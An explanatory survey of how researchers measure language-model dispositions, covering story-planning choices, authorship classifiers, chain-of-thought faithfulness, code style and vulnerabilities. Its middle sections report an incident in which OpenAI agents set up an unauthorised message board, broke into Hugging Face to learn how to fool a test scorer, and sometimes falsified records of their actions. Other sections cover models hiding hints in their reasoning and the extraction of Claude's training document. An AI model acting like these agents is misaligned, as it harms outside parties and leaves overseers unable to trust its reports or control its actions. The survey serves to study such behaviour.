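Freely written stories are hard to compare because each has its own characters and events. In *Narrative Landscape* (2026), Jung, Choi and colleagues therefore gave six models a fixed list of 200 story constraints, 50 each for events, style, character and setting. In each run, a model had to pick exactly 20 constraints for planning one story and justify every pick. Each model did this 160 times under each of three instructions (a basic one, one stressing quality and one stressing creativity), for a total of 2,880 runs. The researchers shuffled the list before each run so that a habit of picking early items would not be mistaken for a preference about stories.

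To measure consistency, Jung and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of constraints that a model picked in two runs. J is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For diversity, they used the effective number of constraints,

EN = 1 / Σ p_k²

where p_k is the share of all picks that went to constraint k. A model that always picked the same 20 would have an EN of 20, and one that used all 200 equally would have an EN of 200. The table gives the results under the basic instruction. The number of shared picks is calculated from J, and the last row shows roughly what random picking would produce.

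| Model | J | Picks shared by two runs | EN | Constraints ever picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 9.4 of 20 | 42.8 | 123 |
| o4-mini | 0.22 | 7.3 | 55.3 | 159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20 | 6.7 | 60.2 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.19 | 6.3 | 64.2 | 196 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | 4.7 | 83.9 | 200 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.08 | 3.0 | 130.0 | 200 |
| Random picking | 0.05 | 2.0 | 200 | 200 |

When the number of picks is fixed, consistency and diversity, which Jung and colleagues treat as two dimensions of a disposition, are almost the same measurement. A constraint with share p_k of the picks appears in a fraction 20p_k of the runs, so the chance that two runs both contain it is (20p_k)². Summed over all constraints, these chances give an expected overlap of about 400/EN picks between two runs, or 9.3 for GPT-5 and 3.1 for Qwen-Max. The ranking by J is therefore the exact reverse of the ranking by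 EN in all 18 combinations of model and instruction.

GPT-5 has firm preferences on this task. It repeats nearly half its picks from run to run, and in 160 runs it never chose 77 of the constraints. Two runs of Qwen-Max share only about one more pick than two random selections would. However, a model may favour a type of constraint without favouring any particular constraint of that type. *Style over Story* (Jung et al., 2025), an earlier study with the same list, found that Qwen-Max chose to imitate a named author about seven times as often as Gemini did, while GPT-5 never chose this.

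The scores measure how firmly a model chooses, but not what it prefers. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be a hopeful writer or a cynical one, its consistency and diversity barely differed between the two roles, but it picked very different constraints. The earlier study, which looked at the content of the choices, found that, overall, the models picked constraints on style 1.78 times as often as constraints on events, and positive turns of events about twice as often as expected by chance. The preference for positive turns fits the happy endings in freely written stories.

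Models might choose style only because they find it easy. To check this, Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which constraints would be easiest to carry out, and it picked style 11% less often than when they asked which would make a better story. This check is also a self-report, so it relies on the model knowing what it finds easy. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet shown that a model's choices predict the stories it writes. Until someone does, the study is good evidence about how models choose from a list of constraints when planning a story, but weaker evidence about the stories they write.

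### Recognising the author

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new texts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Further experiments with altered texts suggest that the classifier could achieve most of this accuracy even if the models didn't have distinct personalities.

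When the researchers shuffled the words of each text, a classifier trained on the shuffled texts still identified the model 88.9% of the time. Shuffling makes "the doctor lied to the patient" indistinguishable from "the patient lied to the doctor", so most of what identifies a model doesn't depend on who did what to whom. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". When the researchers replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type, accuracy was 73.1%.

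Accuracy was still 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the texts, and 58.1% after it had summarised them, so it doesn't depend only on exact wording. Some of the remaining difference between models is in substance. But when a judge model described how GPT-4o and Claude differed, it mainly mentioned that GPT-4o went into more detail and Claude was more concise. A preference for long explanations is a disposition, and it may matter to a busy reader, but it isn't evidence of whether the model would deceive them.

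Style also passes easily from one model to another. After Sun, Yin and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where 50% is chance. A harmless model and a malicious one could pick up the same phrases this way. Identifying which model wrote a document is useful mainly when someone has already measured that model's other dispositions and wants to know whether the results apply.

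The subjects that models choose are revealing and differ between models. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examined what models wrote when given almost no instruction. The Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and the DeepSeek models, unlike all the others, wrote almost no fiction. A classifier identified the model family a text came from 80.4% of the time, but the individual model only 49.6%.

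### Elias and the lighthouse

A classifier needs only small, regular differences, so models can be easy to tell apart even when they write much the same thing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from four developers for a story 20,000 times, with prompts such as "Write a story". About half the stories contained a lighthouse, more than a quarter contained the name Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words.

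The models very consistently put lighthouses in their stories without being asked, but this doesn't show that they value lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of one model, OLMo 3, and found that the 11 words were rare in its general training text and appeared in fewer than 4% of the stories used in post-training. Many of the other stories contained copyrighted characters or adult content, and they suspect that post-training steers models away from these and leaves them with the safe stories. A liking for reconciliation could have a similar origin.

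Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found such convergence well beyond fiction. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the replies were. Software converted each reply into a vector and scored a pair close to 1 if their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. For 79% of requests, replies from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and most wrote that time is a river.

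These figures exaggerate how alike the ideas are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Replies to one request share a topic and a format, which raises the score whatever ideas they contain. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected their own set of metaphors about time, 80.5% of the replies included a river, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

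They also object that Jiang and colleagues had no human replies for comparison. Two studies of fiction do compare models with people. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten models were more alike than stories people had posted on Reddit. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, compared over 10,000 published human stories with five models' stories on the same premises, using only narrative decisions such as whether the plot jumps in time. The models' stories clustered together, with tidy plots and themes spelled out. The models still had individual habits, such as Claude's flat escalation of events and GPT's use of gossip to move the plot. Part of the greater variety in the human stories comes from the number of authors, since one novelist's collected stories might look repetitive too.

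A habit that all models share is still a disposition of each of them, and it can be used to predict a model's next story fairly safely. But it doesn't distinguish one model from the others. If Claude's characters always reconcile in the end and GPT's do too, this is no reason to think Claude is gentler than GPT. And if five models prefer the same ending because they all learned it from similar data, their preferences are not five independent opinions.

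### Values in real conversations

Most of what models write is advice, emails and explanations rather than fiction. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied such text by sampling 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect privacy, they had a judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the conversations and list the values in Claude's replies. They define a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a reply. If a user complains that her job doesn't match her role, and Claude suggests that she reshape it, the judge might record "personal agency".

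It found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Claude supported the values that users expressed in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. These two figures rise to about 66% and 8% when conversations in which the judge identified no user values are excluded.

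Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values in 98.8% of the cases they checked, so the judge was not making them up. But almost any competent reply could count as helpful or clear, and the study did not compare Claude with other companies' models. Huang and colleagues also warn that a Claude model may be predisposed to label Claude's replies as helpful.

A bigger difficulty is that the values Claude expresses depend on what users ask for. It expressed "healthy boundaries" when people wanted relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when they asked about disputed events. The overall percentages can therefore change with the mix of requests even if the model doesn't, as with the model that misbehaves in only one setting. Claude also often repeated users' values back to them. When it supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values in 20.1% of cases.

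The study therefore describes that week's conversations well, but learning Claude's dispositions requires looking at each kind of request separately. The 3.0% of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted are especially informative, because Claude expressed values that the user was arguing against. Huang and colleagues also think that values show most clearly when they are challenged. But most of these conversations probably involved requests that broke Anthropic's rules, so they show how Claude defends the limits it was trained to keep and reveal much less about what it would do where its training set no clear limit.

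### Documents about the model

Developers also write documents about how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents are evidence of what the developers intend, but only the model's behaviour can show whether training achieved it.

A document about a model is easy to confuse with the model's own output when the model produces the document. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its system prompt, and the reply mentioned a section called "soul_overview". Models often make up such details. But when Weiss regenerated the response ten times, the text was the same except for one missing parenthesis, as Willison (2025) recounts on his blog. Weiss eventually extracted a long description of Claude's character and values that was not in the system prompt.

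Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the extracted text "is based on a real document and we did train Claude on it". WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that she said the training included supervised learning, in which a model learns from example texts. Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide* reports that she called the extracted versions largely faithful but not always exact. In January 2026, Anthropic published the full constitution, which is more than 35,000 tokens long (Willison, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

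Askell's statement establishes where the text came from, but not that Claude behaves as the document describes. Claude's ability to recite it doesn't establish that either, since a model can memorise a text through training whether or not it adopts what the text recommends. The training may well have changed Claude's conduct, but one has to look at the conduct to find out.

A constitution is more useful as a source of predictions. If it says that the model should tell users unwelcome truths, an evaluator can give the model business plans with a fatal flaw, from users who have already quit their jobs, and count how often it points out the flaw without being asked. The evaluator should also include sound plans, because otherwise a model that claims every plan has a fatal flaw would get a perfect score.

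## Reasoning traces and the records of agents

Counting how often a model points out the fatal flaw in a business plan does not explain its behaviour. A model may keep quiet because it is disposed to please the user or because it missed the flaw, and the two explanations predict different behaviour elsewhere. Many models now write a reasoning trace before they answer or act, and the trace seems a natural place to look for the reason.

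Suppose an agent cleaning up a server writes "The disk is nearly full, so I'll delete the old logs" and then deletes them. The sentence may have caused the deletion, because a model's own words become part of its context and affect what it does next. Or the full disk may have led the agent both to write the sentence and to delete the logs, without the sentence affecting the deletion. Or the sentence may be a justification for a choice the agent was going to make anyway. An agent that always deletes old logs would delete them from an empty disk too, and give some other reason.

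An evaluator can try to tell these cases apart by rewriting the sentence so that the agent seems to have found plenty of space, or by freeing up disk space and restarting the agent.

| The sentence | If she rewrites it | If she frees up space |
|---|---|---|
| causes the deletion | The logs stay | The logs stay |
| accompanies it | The agent deletes them | The logs stay |
| justifies it | The agent deletes them | The agent deletes them and gives another reason |

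A reasoning trace can be good evidence of an agent's motive even if it didn't influence the act. If an agent deleted logs because the disk was full, a trace that gives this reason is accurate whether or not writing it led to the deletion. One test for influence is to rewrite the stated reason and see whether the agent acts differently. This test is imperfect because the new text is a prefill, which the agent may ignore after noticing that it didn't write those words.

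### The argument from stated reasons

Someone who reads a motive off a trace is relying on an argument like this:

1. The model wrote that it was doing A for reason R, and the reader has understood it correctly.
2. R made a difference to whether the model did A.
3. No reason that the model left out mattered more.
4. R would also move the model in other situations.
5. Therefore the model is disposed to act for reason R.

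Some models reason in terse notes with incomplete grammar, which makes their traces hard to understand. A trace can also have gaps, or the reader may have only someone else's summary of it.

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by altering the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), a model answered eight kinds of multiple-choice question. The researchers cut its reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes each of these tests. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model may not have needed it. The effect of the reasoning on the answer varied a good deal from task to task.

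Task difficulty is one likely cause of that variation. A model can name the capital of France without writing anything first, so a mistake in its reasoning may not affect the answer. It usually can't multiply two ten-digit numbers without written working, so changing a digit in that working will probably change the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also inserts errors and follows their effects, focuses on how task difficulty shapes the causal role of the trace.

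A reasoning trace is probably better evidence of how an agent meant to reach its goal than of why it had that goal. Planning several days of work is hard, and an agent probably has to write the plan down to follow it. But deciding whether to respect a rule takes no calculation, so the agent may be set on breaking it before it writes anything.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) credits Parcalabescu and Frank with the more general objection that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. But a disposition is defined by what a system would do under other conditions, so consistency of outputs under deliberate changes is the right kind of evidence for one.

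### Hints that models don't mention

It is difficult to check whether a model has left out the real reason for its answer, because usually nobody knows what that reason was, so researchers supply one themselves. In a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the researchers assumed the hint was the cause and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

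Both models disclosed hints less often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easier general-knowledge test MMLU. This is compatible with the idea that models rely more on their reasoning when a task is hard, because a model can depend on every line of a long derivation and still leave out the hint that gave it the answer. Traces that left out a hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so length is no reason to trust a trace more. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

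In 2026, Young repeated the main experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Disclosure had almost no relation to a model's size, but more capable models tended to disclose more often, though Young doesn't draw attention to this. The six models that were most accurate without hints had an average disclosure rate of 78%, compared with 60% for the other six.

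So there is no sign here that traces become less informative as models improve, at least among public models of early 2026. Reasoning models also acknowledge what influenced their answers more often than ordinary models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

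DeepSeek-R1 has scored 39%, 59% and 75% on three tests that measure nearly the same thing, which suggests that the score depends a good deal on the test. One difficulty is deciding what counts as disclosure. Young's main method used a judge model to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any trace that contained certain key phrases and passed the rest to a panel of judges. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the first method found disclosure in 53.9% of cases and the second in 97.3%. Evidently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often wrote as though they had reached the answer independently.

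Chance is another difficulty, because Young ran each question once with each hint, and any change to a prompt can change a model's answer. Suppose this alone moves 3% of answers to the hinted option. One hint told the model that it had chosen that option in an earlier conversation. Of the 5,976 runs with this hint, 650 counted as influenced, and 179 would have changed by chance. More than a quarter of the 650 would then have no influence to disclose, which may partly explain why this hint had the lowest disclosure rate, 35.5%.

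*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at option B, find a sound argument for it, and choose B because of that argument. The trace would give a true reason for the answer but leave out what prompted the search. People often do the same, and a scientist isn't usually called dishonest for omitting the chance remark that gave her an idea. The omission matters more when the reader would object to the missing influence, such as a stolen answer key. Young's models disclosed hints of that kind most often, in 79.4% of cases.

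Final answers are much less informative than traces. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models mentioned the hint in 87.5% of their traces but 28.6% of their answers. Young describes this as suppression. The models may also have just been brief, because the prompt asked them to choose one option, not to explain their choice.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In an experiment, the researcher knows the real influence on a model's behaviour because she put it there, but after an accident nobody knows it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates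 AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents exchanged on a message board they had set up without permission. The investigators estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't run it in varied situations to test a motive.

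METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) instead reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating.

The best argument for this is that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already found a way to work out the flag for any task. They didn't dare to use it, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. Many of them were also confident, often correctly, that their own task was impossible, so there was no genuine solution to steal. They still needed a way to make a flag look as if they had obtained it honestly. Most of their joint work in the day or two before the attack had been on that problem, and the attack grew out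 of that work.

The belief about the scorer was false. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags. Someone who knew the real scoring rules and saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to understand them. The trace helps explain the actions because the mistaken belief appears in the agents' reasoning and messages.

METR also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

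| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts do little to distinguish the two main candidate motives. When the labelling model had to name one primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR says the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of someone else's attempt to see how the scorer had treated it. The case for the scorer would be fairly weak without the argument from what the agents already had.

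The traces are more convincing as evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was not the intended way to do the task, and found none that had concluded it was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Statements like these would not appear in a flattering justification, so they are stronger evidence than statements of good intentions would have been.

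METR's confidence is moderate. It writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer. The investigators didn't have time to inspect the labels behind the table carefully. Most transcripts were far too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some recorded actions, though every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR also searched for agents planning to doctor their own reasoning and found none.

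### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, discusses motive more briefly. It calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the tasks, and says they were interested in Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. This fits METR's table, in which 89 of 100 agents had some interest of this kind. But wanting to solve a task is different from wanting to pass it. The scorer's source code is no use to an agent that wants a solution, but it could help one that wants a pass, and that agent may lose interest in doing the work well when nobody is grading it. OpenAI's shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, which is closer to METR's reading.

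OpenAI also describes how similar agents had behaved before, which METR's investigation left out of scope. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach, and it spent a long time trying to get around the block. A few days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking any agent that found it to upload it. OpenAI's account gives no sign that a scorer was involved in either case. Together with the July case, they suggest a broader disposition to keep looking for a way around when a task is blocked, including ways that nobody has allowed. OpenAI says it had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The May cases can't show whether the agents were trying to finish the task or to earn the reward for it, because getting the missing files would have helped with both.

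### A thousand copies on one message board

Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This doesn't imply a 90% propensity to attack other companies, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the ones that found the board were often those with impossible tasks. The agents also watched one another, and participation climbed from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that a line of attack worked. Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

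When agents influence one another, a large number of them can amount to very little evidence. If the decisions of any two agents on a board correlate at ρ, then n agents are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating how often agents would join on another board like it. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 533 agents are worth about ten, and adding more agents to the same board could never raise that above ten. METR's 100 labelled agents share the problem, since all of them joined at the same hour and had been reading the same messages.

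A rare tendency can also look common. Suppose an agent working alone would start an attack once in a thousand runs, but nearly every agent would join one that had already begun. On a board with 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or 70%. Most such boards would produce hundreds of attackers, although tests of single agents would almost always find nothing. In July, an agent called PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

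None of this excuses the model, because nearly all the agents were copies of one set of weights, so the peers they followed were the same model in slightly different situations. A readiness to follow copies of itself into an attack is also a disposition. Because it depends partly on other agents, it poses less risk to a company that runs one agent at a time than to one that runs a thousand with a shared channel.

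It is harder to tell whether the agents cared about one another. Many risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and a few called this altruistic. Taking a risk is usually better evidence of a motive than a statement is, but some of these agents believed that their own task was already lost, so they had little to lose. Others seem to have been following orders, like the one that wrote "We should obey collective." A model trained to collaborate might obey without caring about its peers. One agent had first proposed a risky experiment for the common good, but it removed its own version of the experiment shortly before submitting because that version might have spoiled its result.

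The agents also restrained one another, though rarely. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, wondered whether this would be improper, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another objected that it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. If a few more agents had objected as firmly to the attack itself, the figure might have been much lower than 90%, even with the same weights.

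## Code

Most people who use a coding agent look only at its code, if anything, and not at its reasoning or its messages to other agents. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a web page that takes customers' addresses and works out the delivery charge. The agent may put a tidy comment above every function, which is a matter of style. It may write the page in Python when JavaScript would have worked as well, which shows a preference between adequate options. It may leave a gap that lets visitors send commands to the shop's database, and do so more often when the shop sells religious books than when it sells shoes, which means the quality of its code varies with a fact irrelevant to the task. Or it may notice that the automatic tests try only three addresses, and write a page that charges the right amount for those three and nothing for any other. That is evidence of how the agent treats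 the purpose of the task, since the owner wanted a working page and the tests were only a way to check for one.

Style, preference, quality and conduct are easy to confuse because they all appear in the same file. A lack of comments can make code look careless, but comments don't show whether the code is safe or whether the model cheated when writing it.

### Fingerprints

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, had DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT solve 2,869 programming puzzles in four languages, with and without comments, which produced 91,804 programs. They trained a classifier on most of the puzzles to identify which model wrote a program, then tested it on 228 others. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false attributions, was 93% without comments and 98% with them. Random guessing would pick the right model a quarter of the time.

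The classifier first turns a program into a list of numbers, h_base. It then estimates the part that any model's solution to the same puzzle would share, h_com, and subtracts it:

h_spec = h_base − h_com

The subtraction should leave the model's own contribution, but it raised accuracy only slightly, from 92.7% to 93.2% on Java programs without comments. The models' habits were easy to find even without it. Claude chose longer variable names, Qwen wrote the shortest programs, and ChatGPT commented least. The classifier usually did worse on easy puzzles than on hard ones, probably because easy puzzles have one obvious solution that every model writes.

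The comments also helped the classifier recognise models in a programming language it had not been trained on. After training on C, Go and Java, it correctly identified which model had written a Python program 70% of the time without comments and 93% with them. Much of what it had learned was evidently how each model writes English.

The same seems to be true of coding agents in real projects. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,580 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared project, with a title and description, and each saved step of the work has a short commit message. Ghaleb removed the agents' names, links and "Generated with" lines, then trained classifiers to identify the agent from what was left. On a balanced sample, the code alone gave an F1 of 0.59, while the descriptions and commit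 messages gave 0.89. Adding the code to everything else did not improve the result.

Differences in setup may partly explain why Guo and colleagues succeeded with bare code and Ghaleb got a poor result with it. In the puzzles, each model wrote a whole program from nothing, and every model solved the same ones. An agent that adds ten lines to an existing project has to fit them to code that other people wrote. Ghaleb's classifiers also used only the first 4,000 characters of the added code, converted to numbers by general-purpose software that had not been trained for this task.

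The agents' labels identify products rather than sets of weights. Copilot's first commit message was "Initial plan" in 97% of its pull requests, a habit so regular that it may well come from the software around the model. Like the fingerprints that Wang, Xie and colleagues measured within separate harnesses, it helps to identify the product but may disappear if someone runs the same model in different software.

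Accuracy also depends on how much data the classifier has and how many candidates there are. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) used only 411 programs by models, and measured simple features such as length and number of imports. Its classifier could tell models' code from people's answers on the programming site Stack Overflow with 93% accuracy, but it picked the right model out of seven 48% of the time. It mostly confused models from the same family.

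### Do models recognise their own code?

A trained classifier can often identify a program's author, but that doesn't mean the model that wrote the program can recognise it as its own. This matters because companies use models to review other models' code, and a reviewer that recognised its own work might judge it too leniently.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models single programs, a third of them their own, and asked whether they had written them. GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 attempts. A model that always says no is right two thirds of the time here, so plain accuracy makes it look perceptive. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore used balanced accuracy,

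½ [P(yes | own code) + P(no | another model's code)]

which is 50% for any model that ignores the code. On three sets of problems, the five models scored between 49% and 58%.

The models seemed to do much better when they saw two programs and had to pick their own, but most of them chose whichever program was longer and better documented. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose programs were usually longer than DeepSeek-V3's and shorter than GPT-5's, was right 84% of the time when the other program came from DeepSeek-V3 but only 32% of the time when it came from GPT-5. Across 14 such pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own program was the longer one.

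When GPT-5.3-Codex was asked which of two programs was by Claude Opus 4.6 and which was by a small Gemini model, it identified Opus's program correctly 7.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It could evidently tell the two styles apart but usually swapped the names. Claude Haiku 4.5 put a docstring, a description at the top of a function, in 98% of its programs, while Opus 4.6 did so in 7 out of 257. GPT-5.3-Codex may have associated documented code with all Claude models. Barkhordar and Thapa can't rule out that it instead attributed the more polished program to the model it rated as stronger.

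Documentation also accounts for much of the one clear case of favouritism. Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini preferred Haiku's in 63% of the same pairs. Haiku also tended to choose the documented program when neither was its own. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, docstrings and type hints (labels that say what kind of data a function takes) and gave local variables neutral names. The programs still worked, but Haiku's preference for its own code disappeared. For most pairs, the trained classifier could still tell which model wrote which program better than chance, so the edits had removed the cues the models were using but not every trace of authorship.

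Two Claude models don't share a habit of documenting code, and the habit isn't a sign of some deeper trait. But comments do affect how models judge code, so someone who uses one model to choose between programs written by other models would do well to remove the comments first.

### Choosing Python

Preferences for languages and libraries (packages of ready-made code) are closer to conduct than style is, because they can affect how fast a program runs and how easily others can maintain it. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that named no library and asked them to use at least one. All eight favored NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which are popular in data science. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

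That figure doesn't measure mistakes, since a program can use NumPy where the reference solution doesn't and still be fine. A task also seems to count if any of a model's three answers imported NumPy, so the share of programs that did is lower. The result does support a shared preference for familiar libraries. The models used pandas in 58% of computation tasks and never used Polars, a newer library that does much the same.

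Twist and colleagues then looked for cases where the usual choice was poor. They asked models for the initial code of five kinds of project for which programmers usually want a fast language, such as a fast-reacting trading platform, and ran each request 100 times. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model chose Rust, a language known for speed and memory safety.

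The models often didn't recommend Python for these projects. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank the best languages, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. Asking a model which language it will use is therefore likely to give a poor prediction, much like asking it to describe its own personality.

The recommended language and the language used can differ without contradiction, because the two prompts are about different stages of a project. "Which language is best for a trading platform?" is about the finished product, while "write the initial code" is a request for a first draft. A programmer who recommends C++ for the product might sensibly write the first draft in Python. Twist and colleagues also correlated the complete rankings and found no significant agreement for languages, but this adds little evidence, because in about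 half of the 40 cases the model used a single language in all 100 runs, which leaves no second place to compare.

Some of this consistency comes from the temperature setting. Twist and colleagues left each model at its default, which was 0.6 to 0.7 for the open models and 1.0 for the closed ones, and the open models varied their libraries less. The eight models are also old by now, and they were not working within existing projects. Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents in real projects use a wider range of libraries.

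### An industrial control system in Tibet

In both studies the models had a free choice, so nobody could call one answer wrong. By contrast, hardly any user wants security flaws, and a fact about the customer that is irrelevant to the task should not make them more common.

The security company CrowdStrike reported such an effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 coding tasks, such as handling passwords or querying a database. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most of its 121 versions also mentioned a customer, a place or a group, for example "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A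 judge model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code in 85 responses that a person had also scored.

DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt had no extra phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned the control system in Tibet. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

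In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its worst results. CrowdStrike gives a vulnerability rate for this one very specific customer, but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general, and Uren assumes those rates were less striking.

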